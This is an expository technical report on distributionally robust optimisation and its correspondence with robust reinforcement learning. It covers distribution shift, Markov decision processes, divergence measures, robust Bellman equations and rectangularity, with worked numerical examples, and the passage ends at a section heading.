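# Distributionally robust optimisation in supervised learning and its correspondence with robust reinforcement learning

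## Background: learning under one distribution and acting under another

Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) is a branch of mathematical optimisation for decisions whose outcomes depend on a probability distribution that the decision-maker does not know exactly. In supervised learning, where a program learns from labelled examples to predict the labels of new ones, researchers use DRO to train predictors that should keep working when the new examples differ from the old. Robust reinforcement learning has the same aim for an agent that acts step by step in an environment, which may respond to actions differently from the one in which the agent learned. Each field starts from a standard theory that assumes a single distribution.

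### Empirical risk minimisation

Sterkenburg (2026), in *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*, borrows a textbook example. Someone sets up an underwater camera to count the sea bass passing through a narrow stretch of river. Software reduces each picture to two numbers, the size of the main object and the average brightness. A person labels a batch of pictures by hand, and a learning algorithm uses the batch to produce a classifier, a function h that labels any picture "sea bass" or "not".

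Write x for a picture, y for its true label and ℓ(h(x), y) for the loss, the cost of predicting h(x) when the truth is y. The simplest loss is 0 for a correct answer and 1 for a wrong one. If pictures and labels come from a distribution P, the expected loss, or risk, of h is

R(h) = E_P ℓ(h(x), y).

Nobody can compute this without knowing P. The learner can compute the average loss on the n training examples,

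R̂(h) = (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(h(xᵢ), yᵢ),

and empirical risk minimisation (ERM) picks, from some class of candidate classifiers, one with the lowest R̂. Suppose the batch holds 900 daytime and 100 night-time pictures, and there are two candidates. Classifier A gets 9 of the daytime pictures wrong and 50 of the night-time ones; classifier B gets 72 and 10 wrong. Their training errors are 5.9% and 8.2%, so ERM picks A.

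For one fixed classifier h, R̂(h) converges to R(h) by the law of large numbers, but ERM chooses its classifier after seeing the data, so it tends to pick one whose training error is low partly by chance. Some communities call this the optimiser's curse and others call it overfitting (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024, *Distributionally Robust Optimization*). The usual guarantee therefore relies on uniform convergence, which means that, with high probability, training error and risk differ by at most ε for all candidates at once. The risk of ERM's choice is then at most its training error plus ε. That training error is no higher than the training error of the lowest-risk candidate, which is at most that candidate's risk plus ε. The risk of ERM's choice is therefore within 2ε of the lowest risk in the class.

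If a finite class contains a perfect classifier, ERM chooses a classifier that makes no errors on the training examples. A classifier with risk above ε classifies n independent examples without error with probability at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is below e^(−εn). Summing this bound over the class and setting the total equal to δ shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, ERM's choice has risk no higher than (ln |H| + ln(1/δ))/n, where |H| is the number of candidates. With a thousand candidates, a thousand pictures and δ = 0.05, the bound is just under 1%. *Reasoning with random sets* (2024) derives a bound of this order and notes that it depends on training and test data having the same distribution.

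That condition is easy to overlook because the theory allows P to be any distribution, as Von Luxburg and Schölkopf (2008) stress in *Statistical Learning Theory*. But P must stay fixed, and the examples must be drawn from it independently. They give drug discovery as a case where the second requirement fails, since chemists choose by hand which compounds to test. How often the assumption holds in practice is disputed. Sterkenburg cites one statistician who finds it quite realistic in some situations and another who is more sceptical.

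If the camera now takes half its pictures at night and the error rates within day and night stay the same, A errs on 25.5% of pictures and B on 9%. A's training error was a good estimate of its risk under the old mixture, and a larger batch with the same mixture would only have confirmed the choice of A.

### Ways for the data to change

The joint distribution of inputs and labels factors as P(x, y) = P(x) P(y | x), and either factor can change. In covariate shift, P(x) changes but P(y | x) does not. The standard example, which *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) also uses, is a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night. In concept shift, P(y | x) changes.

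*Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) studies both kinds of shift with a classifier that predicts from census data whether a person has a job. If the target population is older, the distribution of the inputs x has shifted. If people with identical census entries are less likely to have a job there, P(y | x) has shifted. Reweighting the training data can correct for the older population, but no reweighting of x can reveal a relation that the training data do not contain. Learning that relation requires a missing variable or new labels from the target population. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Distribution Shifts*, compared 172 pairs of distributions from 8 tabular datasets and found that shifts in P(y | x) were the most common, although the machine-learning literature concentrates on shifts in the inputs. The pattern may well be different for images.

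The two-way split fails when the target distribution contains inputs that the training distribution never produces. The training distribution does not define P(y | x) at such an x, so there is no training value to compare with the target's P(y | x). *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) raises this objection to the usual definition of concept shift and proposes a replacement. This report calls the presence of such inputs support shift, because the support of a distribution is the set of outcomes it can produce.

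A distribution can also shift because group proportions change. The population is then a mixture of groups whose weights change while the distribution within each group stays the same, as with the day and night pictures. When the groups are the label classes, *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) calls this prior probability shift and cautions that its difference from covariate shift is subtle. For example, a sea bass might be twice as likely as any other object to produce a particular blurred picture. If 10% of passing objects are sea bass, Bayes' rule gives an 18% chance that the picture shows one. If the proportion rises to 40% in a migration season, the chance rises to 57%, and sea bass becomes the better label. P(y | x) has changed even though sea bass look the same as before. The same happens with any group that the inputs do not reveal. When x does reveal the group,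 as brightness reveals night, a change in weights is only a covariate shift.

### Markov decision processes

A classifier's answer has no effect on the next picture. An agent's action does affect what it meets next, and the standard model for this is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states, a set of actions, a transition kernel P(s′ | s, a), which is the probability of reaching state s′ after action a in state s, a reward r(s, a), and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that shrinks a reward with every step of delay. A policy π is a rule for choosing an action in each state. Its value function is the expected discounted sum of rewards from a given starting state:

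V^π(s) = E( r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … | s₀ = s ).

*Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) takes rewards to lie between 0 and 1, so no value can exceed 1/(1 − γ). It calls this bound the effective horizon because the bound indicates how far ahead rewards still count.

The Bellman equation splits the sum into the first reward and everything after it. For a deterministic policy,

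V^π(s) = r(s, π(s)) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, π(s)) V^π(s′),

with the sum running over next states s′. Consider a machine that is either working or broken. While it works, the operator can run it fast, for a reward of 1 and a 10% chance of finding it broken at the next step, or slowly, for a reward of 0.8 and no risk. A broken machine earns nothing, and repair succeeds with probability one half at each step. Let γ = 0.9. The Bellman equation for always running fast is a pair of linear equations:

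V(working) = 1 + 0.9 × (0.9 V(working) + 0.1 V(broken))

V(broken) = 0 + 0.9 × (0.5 V(working) + 0.5 V(broken))

Running fast has a value of 8.59 from the working state and 7.03 from the broken one. Running slowly forever has a value of 0.8/(1 − 0.9) = 8 from the working state, so running fast is better.

To find the best policy directly, one uses the Q-function, Q(s, a), the value of taking action a now and following a given policy afterwards. For the optimal policy it satisfies

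Q\*(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) max Q\*(s′, a′),

where the maximum is over the next action a′. In the example Q\*(working, fast) is 8.59 and Q\*(working, slow) is 8.53: a single slow step costs very little. When the kernel is known, value iteration solves the equation by starting from any guess and applying the right-hand side again and again. Each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ. From a guess of zero, 65 rounds bring the error in the example below 0.01.

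### Learning from sampled transitions

A learner that doesn't know the transition kernel has to work from samples of it, and the theory distinguishes three ways of getting them. One is a generative model, which here means a simulator, not a program that generates text or pictures. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) describes it as an oracle that takes any state and action and returns an independent sample of the next state. This setting is the most favourable to the learner, and in *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, Chi, Chen and Wei (2025) argue that it is worth studying partly because it provides benchmarks for the others.

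In offline learning, the learner has only a fixed dataset, which some earlier policy produced. If the previous operator always ran a machine slowly, the log contains no information on how often fast running breaks it, and the learner cannot run the machine to find out. In online learning, the agent can collect new data, but it has to reach a state before it can try anything there, and it gives up reward every time it tries a doubtful action.

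Whatever the source of the data, a model-based method first estimates the kernel by counting. If 12 out of 100 fast runs ended in a breakdown, the estimated breakdown probability is 0.12. The method then solves the Bellman equation as if the estimate were the truth. With this estimate, it would still choose fast running. The two policies have equal value at a breakdown probability of about 0.153, so an unlucky sample with 16 breakdowns would have led to the wrong choice.

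A model-free method never builds the kernel. The best-known one, Q-learning, keeps a table of Q-values and, after observing a move from s to s′ under action a, changes one entry:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − η) Q(s, a) + η ( r(s, a) + γ max Q(s′, a′) ),

where η is a step size between 0 and 1. Say the table currently gives the working state a best value of 8, through fast running, and the broken state a value of 7, and η = 0.1. If the machine runs fast and survives, the target in the large bracket is 1 + 0.9 × 8 = 8.2 and the entry rises from 8 to 8.02. If it breaks, the target is 7.3 and the entry falls to 7.93. Neither target is right on its own. But their average, weighted 0.9 and 0.1, is 8.11, which is exactly what the Bellman equation with the true kernel would give. Jiao and Li (2025), in *Provably Efficient Q-learning for Robust Reinforcement Learning*, state this property in general: given the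 current table, the sampled target is an unbiased estimate of the Bellman update. It holds because the update contains a plain expectation over next states, and one draw from a distribution is an unbiased estimate of a mean under it.

Model-free methods use less memory but need more data. With S states and A actions, a full kernel has S²A entries and a Q-table has SA. For 1,000 states and 10 actions, the kernel has ten million entries and the Q-table has ten thousand. Chi and colleagues report that, with a generative model, the model-based approach finds a policy within ε of optimal using on the order of SA/((1 − γ)³ε²) samples, which no method can improve on by more than logarithmic factors. They report that plain Q-learning needs more samples by a factor of 1/(1 − γ).

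### When the environment itself changes

These methods all learn about the kernel that produced their samples, called the nominal kernel. The counterpart of distribution shift is a different kernel at deployment. *Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a survey, gives the sim-to-real gap as the common case, in which engineers train in simulation because real trials are expensive, but the simulator rarely captures every physical aspect of the real system. Physical parameters can also vary between machines or drift over time.

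Suppose the breakdown probability under fast running is really 0.3. The value of running fast drops from 8.59 to 6.71, and slow running, still worth 8, becomes the better policy. Measured with the old values, the change reduces the value by 0.9 × 0.2 × (8.59 − 7.03) = 0.28 at a single step. This loss recurs at every visit to the working state, so multiplying it by the discounted number of visits, 6.71, gives the full loss of 1.89. A classifier facing the same error on each picture would incur the loss once per picture.

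An agent's policy can also change the states it sees, even when the environment stays the same. Under the nominal kernel, a machine that always runs fast is broken a sixth of the time in the long run, while one that always runs slowly is never broken once it works. Offline learning has to handle this shift even when the kernel is fixed. If the breakdown probability rises to 0.3, the broken share under fast running rises to three eighths, and this change comes from the kernel. Someone who cannot predict how the data or the dynamics will change may want a predictor or policy that performs tolerably across a range of possibilities, even if it does somewhat worse under the nominal distribution or kernel.

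### Measuring the size of a shift

To speak of a range one needs a measure of how far apart two distributions are. Let P₀ be the nominal distribution and P another one over the same finite set of outcomes i. Chen and colleagues define the first three measures below for general distributions; in the finite case they are

- total variation: TV(P, P₀) = ½ Σ |P(i) − P₀(i)|
- Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence: KL(P ‖ P₀) = Σ P(i) ln( P(i)/P₀(i) )
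- χ² divergence: χ²(P ‖ P₀) = Σ (P(i) − P₀(i))²/P₀(i)
- Wasserstein distance: W(P, P₀) = min Σ m(i, j) d(i, j)

In the last formula, d(i, j) is a distance between outcomes i and j, m(i, j) is the amount of probability moved from i to j, and the minimum, called the optimal transport cost, is over all ways of moving probability that turn P₀ into P.

When the machine runs fast, the nominal distribution over "working" and "broken" is (0.9, 0.1) and the shifted one is (0.7, 0.3). The last column of the table adds the pair for slow running, where the machine never broke in training but breaks 10% of the time in use.

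| Measure | (0.7, 0.3) from nominal (0.9, 0.1) | (0.9, 0.1) from nominal (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| KL divergence | 0.154 | infinite |
| χ² divergence | 0.444 | infinite |
| Wasserstein, states at distance 1 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

Total variation is the largest difference in probability that the two distributions give to any event, and never exceeds 1. KL and χ² depend on ratios of probabilities, so they penalise a change in a rare outcome heavily and become infinite when an outcome has positive probability under P but zero probability under P₀. They are also asymmetric. Swapping the distributions in the first pair changes the KL divergence from 0.154 to 0.116. Chen and colleagues quote the standard ordering 2TV² ≤ KL ≤ χ². For the first pair, these values are 0.08, 0.154 and 0.444, so the same number represents quite different amounts of shift under different measures.

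Only the Wasserstein distance depends on how far apart the outcomes are. If every picture from the river camera has brightness 0.50, and wear on the sensor changes every brightness to 0.51, the total variation is 1, its maximum, and the KL and χ² divergences are infinite, but the Wasserstein distance is only 0.01. If the share of night pictures instead rises from 10% to 50%, the KL divergence is only 0.51, provided no picture could belong to both the day and night groups. The Wasserstein distance is larger than in the first example, because 40% of the probability has to move from daylight brightness to night brightness.

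## The min-max problem that the two fields share

ERM and the standard theory of MDPs both optimise an expected value under a single distribution. Their robust versions put a set of distributions in its place and score each decision by the worst member of the set. For a distance or divergence D and a radius ρ, the ambiguity set around a nominal distribution P₀ is

U = { P : D(P, P₀) ≤ ρ }.

DRO looks for the predictor that solves

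min over h of max over P in U of E_P ℓ(h(x), y).

A robust MDP asks for the policy that solves

max over π of min over P in U of V^π_P(s₀),

where P is now a transition kernel and V^π_P(s₀) is the value of π from the starting state s₀ when P governs the transitions. Authors in both fields describe the inner problem as the move of an adversary, or of "nature", who sees the decision-maker's choice and answers with the worst distribution in the set. Bäuerle and Glauner (2020), in *Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes and their Connection to Risk Measures*, call the sequential version a Stackelberg game, which is a game where one player commits first and the other responds.

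In the river camera example, if the share of night pictures can range from 0 to 20% around its nominal 10%, the worst case for both classifiers is 20%. At that share, A errs on 10.8% of pictures and B on 8.4%, so DRO picks B, although ERM picked A. In the machine example, if the breakdown probability under fast running can range from 0 to 0.2, the worst case is 0.2. Fast running is then worth 7.53 and slow running 8, so slow running is the robust choice.

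Both answers depend on what the set leaves out. If the adversary may move a tenth of the probability between any two kinds of labelled picture, not only from day to night, it will move it onto pictures that the classifier gets wrong. This adds ten points to either error rate, so A errs on 15.9% and B on 18.2%, and A is again the better choice. The choice for the machine also changes. If slow running may also cause breakdowns, up to 10% of the time, its worst-case value falls to 6.88 and fast running becomes the better choice. These wider sets are total variation balls of radius 0.1. A KL ball of any finite radius would have left slow running free of breakdown risk, because its nominal breakdown probability is zero.

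### Matching the terms

Rectangularity means that the adversary can choose the transition distribution separately at each state and action. For each state-action pair, it then minimises the expected next-state value, Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′), over distributions near P₀(· | s, a). This is the inner problem of DRO with −V(s′) as the loss.

| | DRO in supervised learning | Robust MDP |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | predictor h | policy π |
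| Random outcome | labelled example (x, y) | next state s′ |
| Worth of an outcome | loss ℓ(h(x), y), to keep low | next-state value V(s′), to keep high |
| Centre of the set | training distribution | nominal kernel |
| Radius | one for the whole distribution | usually one for each state or state-action pair |
| Adversary | raises the expected loss | lowers the expected return |

The two problems match exactly when there is only one period. Suppose an agent in state s takes an action a, moves to s′, collects a known payoff u(s′) and stops. The robust problem is to choose a to maximise the smallest value of Σ P(s′ | s, a) u(s′) over the allowed transition probabilities P. This is a DRO problem with loss −u(s′). With more periods, a value function replaces u, and it depends on everything the agent and the adversary do afterwards.

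In *Distributional Robustness and Regularization in Reinforcement Learning*, Derman and Mannor (2020) treat statistical learning as a single-stage decision problem of this kind. The state is the input x, the action is the predicted label, the next state is the true label y, and the payoff is −ℓ(h(x), y). The prediction does not affect the label, so the transition kernel is the same for every action. The adversary in DRO can also change the distribution of inputs, whereas a robust MDP usually fixes the distribution of starting states. Adding a dummy first state that leads to x whatever the agent does makes the input distribution part of the transition kernel, which the adversary can change.

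Contextual bandits lie between the two problems. The learner sees a context, picks an action and receives a reward, but the action has no effect on the next context, as when a website picks one advert for each visitor. *Doubly Robust Distributionally Robust Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning* defines the robust value of a policy as its lowest expected reward over all distributions of contexts and rewards within a KL radius δ of the one that generated the logged data. This set allows for covariate shift (different visitors) and concept shift (the same visitors responding differently).

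The objective is the same as in DRO, but the data are less informative. A correct label lets us compute the loss of every answer a classifier might have given, while the log records only the reward of the advert that the visitor saw. Methods for this problem therefore reweight the log. If the old policy showed an advert to a fifth of visitors with the same context and the new policy would show it to all of them, each reward recorded for that advert in that context counts five times. In an MDP, the action also affects the next context.

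### Two lines of descent

DRO comes from operations research. Kuhn and colleagues trace it to Herbert Scarf's 1958 study of the newsvendor problem, in which a seller must fix an order before knowing the demand. Scarf looked for the order with the highest worst-case expected profit over all demand distributions with a given mean and variance. Rahimian and Mehrotra (2019) report in *Distributionally Robust Optimization: A Review* that the name spread after Delage and Ye used it in 2010 for what others had called minimax stochastic optimisation.

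Most of this early work defined the ambiguity set by moments such as the mean and variance, but very different distributions can share the same moments. Demand that is either 90 or 110, with equal chances, has the same mean and standard deviation as a bell curve centred on 100 with a standard deviation of 10. A set defined by these two numbers includes both distributions, even when thousands of past sales rule one of them out. Ben-Tal and co-authors (2013) and others instead used sets of all distributions within some radius of a reference distribution, usually the empirical one. Moment sets have no such radius. Rahimian and Mehrotra note that, at one extreme, a set containing only the true distribution gives ordinary stochastic optimisation. At the other, a set containing every distribution on the possible outcomes gives robust optimisation, which guards against the single worst outcome and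 ignores probabilities.

The second line began in dynamic programming. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, traces robust MDPs to 1973, also the year Soyster proposed robust optimisation. Both ideas then received little attention for decades. Later authors build on work from 2005, when Iyengar, and independently Nilim and El Ghaoui, showed that under rectangularity a robust Bellman equation determines the robust value. Yang, Zhang and Zhang (2022), in *Towards Theoretical Understandings of Robust Markov Decision Processes*, note that these 2005 papers already used balls around an estimated kernel, including KL and χ² balls. The two lines were never entirely separate, since El Ghaoui had also co-written some of the DRO papers of the early 2000s.

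Xu and Mannor explicitly joined the two fields in 2010, when they proposed the distributionally robust MDP. In their model the kernel is itself random, and the adversary chooses its distribution. Yu and Xu (2015), in *Distributionally Robust Counterpart in Markov Decision Processes*, call this the multi-stage counterpart of DRO. The modeller can state, for example, that the breakdown probability is certainly below 0.3 and is below 0.15 with at least 90% probability. Yu and Xu added constraints on means and variances. Chen, Yu and Haskell (2018), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization for Sequential Decision Making*, brought in Wasserstein balls and other sets from the DRO literature, and compute the policy by solving a sequence of one-stage convex problems.

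If nature draws a new kernel at every step, independently across states, the extra layer of randomness affects the expected return only through the average kernel. Grand-Clément proves that the problem then reduces to an ordinary robust MDP over the set of possible averages, provided that this set is convex and compact. For example, if the breakdown probability is drawn at each step as 0 or 0.2 with equal chances, the machine breaks 10% of the time and fast running is worth 8.59, as before. If nature instead draws the probability once and keeps it, fast running is worth 10 in one case and 7.53 in the other. The reduction fails because the average of these values is 8.77, not 8.59.

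The term "distributionally robust" now has two meanings in reinforcement learning. Xu and Mannor use it for MDPs with a set of distributions over transition kernels. Surveys such as those by Chen and colleagues and by Chi and colleagues use "distributionally robust reinforcement learning" for robust MDPs in general and present the subject as drawing on DRO and supervised learning. This broader use is reasonable, since each row of a kernel is already a distribution. Research on bandits also connects the two fields. Yang and colleagues report that Si and co-authors analysed the KL version for bandits, and that Zhou and co-authors extended the finite-sample results to infinite-horizon reinforcement learning.

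### Two reasons for an ambiguity set

A set of distributions can represent uncertainty about the nominal distribution or the possibility that the deployment distribution will differ from it. Yang and colleagues give both motives together for robust MDPs, but the two require sets of different radii.

In the first case, the environment stays the same and the uncertainty comes from the finite sample. The learner knows only an empirical distribution, so the set is centred there and has to be large enough to contain the nominal distribution. With 12 breakdowns in 100 fast runs, a rough 95% interval for the breakdown probability is 0.06 to 0.18. The upper end is above the break-even point of 0.153, so a robust operator runs the machine slowly. With 1,200 breakdowns in 10,000 runs, the interval is 0.114 to 0.126, and the same operator runs it fast. As data accumulate, the radius shrinks and the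 robust solution approaches the nominal one. If the set contains the nominal kernel, the policy's real return is no lower than its computed worst case, so this guarantee holds with at least the probability that the set contains that kernel.

More training data do not help if the environment changes. Yang and colleagues give the example of a treatment policy for hospital A that has to be learned from hospital B's records. With enough records, the learner would know hospital B perfectly and still not know how far A differs from it. If the machine breaks down 30% of the time in use, the ten thousand runs above hurt an operator who set the radius by sampling error, because they narrow the interval around the wrong rate. A set centred on the nominal kernel needs a total variation radius of at least 0.2 to include the true kernel, and that number must come from outside the training sample, such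 as from engineering knowledge or data from other sites.

In practice both problems occur together. Yang and colleagues, for example, fix the radius, define the target as the robust value around the unknown nominal kernel, and ask how many samples suffice to estimate it. More data reduce the estimation error, but a theorem of this kind does not establish whether the radius covers the change that will actually occur. If the robust solution provably converges to the nominal optimum, that is desirable when sampling error is the only concern, but under a changed environment it means that the protection disappears.

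### Where the correspondence is imperfect

In the risk of a classifier, a sum of losses weighted by P(x, y), the weights do not depend on h. The risk is also linear in P, so for the adversary of DRO twice the shift in the same direction does twice the damage. Grand-Clément writes the return of a policy in a similar form,

Σ μ(s, a) r(s, a),

where μ(s, a) is the expected discounted number of times the agent takes action a in state s. But μ depends on the policy and the kernel together. When the machine always runs fast, raising the breakdown probability from 0.1 to 0.2 cuts the discounted visits to the working state from 8.59 to 7.53, and a further rise to 0.3 cuts them to 6.71. The second step does less damage than the first because the machine is in the working state less often.

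Errors also compound, as the machine with the higher breakdown rate showed. If the loss lies between 0 and 1, a shift of total variation ε changes a classifier's risk by at most ε. In reinforcement learning with rewards between 0 and 1, an error of ε in the kernel changes the value by at most γε/(1 − γ) at one step. The error recurs at every step, so the total change is at most γε/(1 − γ)². For ε = 0.01, the total bound is 0.9 out of a possible 10 when γ = 0.9, and 99 out of a possible 100 when γ = 0.99. This bound is often pessimistic, but the factor of 1/(1 − γ)² also appears in other work. In their Wasserstein model, Derman and Mannor obtain a lower bound on the robust value by subtracting a penalty proportional to the radius, and the constant in that penalty grows at the same rate.

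An agent that acts repeatedly can also learn about the adversary's choice. In an example from Grand-Clément, one of two actions leads to a state with reward 1 and the other to a state with reward 0, and both states lead back to the start. The adversary decides which action is the good one. If it decides only once, the best an agent without memory can do is choose at random on every visit, for an expected discounted return of 2.37 at γ = 0.9. An agent with memory can choose at random once, observe the result and take the good action from then on, which raises the return to 4.29. If the adversary can decide afresh at each visit, memory does not help and the best return is again 2.37. The modeller therefore has to specify whether the transition kernel stays fixed, a choice that does not arise in a single-period problem. Yu and Xu find the fixed-kernel model attractive on statistical grounds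 but hard to solve.

The last difference is in convexity. If the loss is convex in the predictor's parameters, as in logistic regression, then its expectation under each P is convex, and so is the maximum of these expectations over P. DRO therefore keeps the convexity of ERM. (With neural networks neither problem is convex.) In reinforcement learning, the return is not in general concave in the policy, because it contains products of the action probabilities in successive states. Suppose an agent earns 1 only if it turns correctly in two rooms in a row. A policy that always turns correctly earns 1, one that never does earns 0, and one that turns correctly half the time in each room earns ¼ on average. If the return were concave, the third policy would earn at least ½. The return also contains products of transition probabilities, so it is not in general convex in the kernel, which the adversary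 controls.

The return of an ordinary MDP is not concave either, yet value iteration solves the MDP quickly because the policy's choice in one state does not restrict its choice in another. Non-concavity therefore cannot be the whole difficulty. In the robust problem, the uncertainty set may link the adversary's choices across states. Grand-Clément shows that when it does, even computing the worst-case return of one fixed policy can be NP-hard, although the set is convex.

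## When the worst case can be taken one state at a time

Most of the literature rules out links between the adversary's choices in different states by assuming that the ambiguity set U is a product of separate sets U(s, a), one for each state-action pair. Each U(s, a) contains distributions over next states. This is the rectangularity of the previous section, called state-action rectangularity, or sa-rectangularity, to distinguish it from a weaker form. The typical example puts a ball of radius ρ around each row of the nominal kernel:

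U(s, a) = { p : D(p, P₀(· | s, a)) ≤ ρ }.

### The robust Bellman equation

Fix a policy π and consider the adversary's problem. Grand-Clément treats it as an MDP in its own right. The states are the same, an "action" of the adversary in state s is a choice of next-state distributions for that state, and the reward is the agent's reward with its sign reversed. A deterministic policy in this MDP picks one such action per state, and because U is a product, every policy of this kind is a kernel in U. The ordinary theory of MDPs therefore applies to the adversary, and the worst-case value of π satisfies a Bellman equation with a minimum in it:

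V^π(s) = min Σ π(a | s) ( r(s, a) + γ Σ p_a(s′) V^π(s′) ),

where the outer sum runs over actions and the minimum is over one distribution p_a from each U(s, a). Each p_a appears in only one term of the outer sum, so the minimum can move inside it. For given next-state values, the right-hand side is then a weighted average of one number per action. An average never exceeds its largest term, so the agent loses nothing by putting all its weight on the best action. The optimal robust value satisfies

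V(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + γ min over p in U(s, a) of Σ p(s′) V(s′) ].

This is the robust Bellman equation. Taking a maximising action in each state gives a deterministic optimal policy for an sa-rectangular problem. Grand-Clément shows that this holds even if the sets U(s, a) are not convex, provided they are compact.

The inner minimum is the DRO problem of the previous section, with −V(s′) as the loss. With 1,000 states and 10 actions, one sweep through the table requires solving 10,000 of these problems. The nominal distributions and the radius stay the same from sweep to sweep, but the losses change because V changes.

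Return to the machine and let the breakdown probability range from 0 to 0.2 under fast running and from 0 to 0.1 under slow running, with repair still succeeding half the time. Start from a guess of 8 for the working state and 7 for the broken one. The broken state is worth less, so the adversary picks the highest breakdown probability for each action:

fast: 1 + 0.9 × (0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 7) = 8.02

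slow: 0.8 + 0.9 × (0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 7) = 7.91

The new values are 8.02 for the working state and 0.9 × 7.5 = 6.75 for the broken state. With further sweeps, they converge to 7.53 and 6.16, where 7.53 is the worst-case value of fast running from the previous section.

Convergence follows from the same argument as for an ordinary MDP, with an extra step to handle the minimum over distributions. If two guesses V and W differ by at most d in every state, their expected values under any single distribution also differ by at most d. Let p be the distribution that minimises the expectation of W. The expectation of V under p is at most d above that minimum, so the minimum for V is too. The same holds with V and W swapped, so the two minima differ by at most d. Taking the maximum over actions does not widen the gap, and the discount factor shrinks it to γd. The operator on the right-hand side is therefore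 a γ-contraction, so it has exactly one fixed point and value iteration approaches it at the usual rate. If a sweep changes no entry by more than ε(1 − γ), the guess before that sweep was within ε of the robust value, and a policy that is greedy for that guess loses at most 2γε/(1 − γ) in robust value.

Robustness adds computation because each backup now contains a minimisation, though duality makes it possible to solve this quickly for the common uncertainty sets. Linear programming, another standard way to solve an ordinary MDP, does not carry over directly, because a maximum of minima is in general neither convex nor concave in V.

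### One choice per state

State-action rectangularity often gives the adversary too much freedom. Wang, Si and colleagues (2025), in *On the Foundation of Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a shop that orders stock every day without knowing the distribution of demand. The adversary may choose a different demand distribution for each order size, with low demand after a large order and high demand after a small one. Demand can't depend on the order in this way if customers don't know how much the shop ordered.

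The weaker condition is state rectangularity, or s-rectangularity. Here U is a product of sets U(s), one per state, and each member of U(s) fixes the next-state distributions of all actions in s together. In the shop, the adversary may then vary demand with the stock level but has to use the same demand distribution for every order. Every sa-rectangular set is also s-rectangular. The Bellman equation becomes

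V(s) = max over π(· | s) of min over p in U(s) of Σ π(a | s) ( r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | a) V(s′) ).

The minimum can no longer move inside the sum over actions, since a single choice of p affects every term, and the agent may now do better by randomising. *Rectangularity and duality of distributionally robust Markov Decision Processes* (Li and Shapiro, 2023) gives an example with two actions. "Left" leads to a costly state with probability p and "right" leads there with probability 1 − p, where p can be anything from 0 to 1. If the cost is 1, either action alone has a worst-case cost of 1. Tossing a fair coin to choose between them has an expected cost of p/2 + (1 − p)/2 = ½ for every p, and this is the only optimal policy. If each action had its own p, as under sa-rectangularity, the adversary could make both actions lead to the costly state with probability 1, and randomising would not reduce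 the worst-case cost.

Wang and colleagues explain the difference by what the adversary knows when it chooses p. Under sa-rectangularity it sees the agent's action, but under s-rectangularity it sees only the state, so it must choose p before the agent randomly draws an action.

Randomised policies have practical drawbacks. Grand-Clément points out that a doctor may find it hard to accept a treatment rule that draws random numbers. The optimal probabilities can also be irrational even when all the inputs are simple fractions. In one of his two-state examples, the agent should take one action with probability √3 − 1, about 0.73, so an algorithm that works with fractions can only approximate the optimum. However, an optimal policy need not mix more actions in state s than the dimension of U(s) plus one, so two actions are enough when a single parameter is unknown.

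### A parameter shared between states

Both kinds of rectangularity exclude links between states, but real uncertainty often has them. For example, suppose a robot has to climb a ramp and then slide a crate across the same floor, where p measures how slippery the floor is. The climb, step A, fails with probability p because the wheels need grip, and the slide, step B, fails with probability 1 − p because the crate sticks on a rough floor. Each success earns a reward of 1, the robot attempts B whether or not A succeeded, and there is no discounting.

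The expected total is (1 − p) + p = 1 on any floor. At p = 1 the robot loses the reward for A and at p = 0 it loses the reward for B, but no floor removes both. The kernels for all p between 0 and 1 form a convex set, which is not rectangular because p appears in two states. The smallest rectangular set that contains them lets the adversary use p = 1 on the ramp and p = 0 for the crate, so the robot loses both rewards. A planner that used this set would choose a guaranteed reward of 0.1 over the task, although the task earns 1 on average on every possible floor.

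Enlarging a set can only lower the worst case, so the rectangular value errs on the side of caution and is a lower bound on the coupled one. The robust Bellman equation computes this lower bound even when given the coupled set, because in each state it uses only the kernels' transition probabilities from that state. According to Grand-Clément, the state-by-state operator is a contraction for any compact set, but without rectangularity its fixed point need not be the robust value. For the robot, the fixed point is 0 and the robust value is 1. *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) states less precisely that contractive robust Bellman operators do not exist for non-rectangular sets.

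When states or actions share an uncertain parameter, the worst case can still be taken separately for each if the same parameter value is worst for all of them. In another example from Li and Shapiro, "left" leads to the costly state with probability p and "right" with probability (1 + p)/3. The uncertainty set is not sa-rectangular, but p = 1 is worst for both actions, so choosing the worst p separately for each action gives the same result. "Right" is the better choice because its worst-case probability of reaching the costly state is ⅔, compared with 1 for "left".

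Whether rectangularity is reasonable depends on what the ambiguity set represents. If it represents sampling error, and the learner drew separate samples for each state-action pair, the errors at different pairs are independent. A product of intervals then describes them fairly well, although the errors are unlikely to all be in the worst direction at once. Changes in the environment more often have a common cause, such as a wet floor or a worn bearing, that affects many transitions together.

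Coupling also undermines the idea that each state has a best action. Grand-Clément demonstrates this with a process that pays a reward once and then stops mattering. In state X the best action pays 1 − p on average. In state Y the agent can play safe for 0 or take a gamble that pays 2p − 1 on average. If the process is certain to start in Y, the worst p is 0, the gamble loses 1, and the agent should play safe. If it starts in X or Y with equal chances, always playing safe in Y guarantees nothing, because at p = 1 both states pay 0. Gambling half the time in Y guarantees

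½ (1 − p) + ½ × ½ (2p − 1) = ¼

for every p. The gamble pays well when X pays badly, so it works as a hedge. The right action in Y therefore depends on the chance that the process might have started in X instead, and a recursion that only looks forward from Y has no access to this.

### Solving problems without rectangularity

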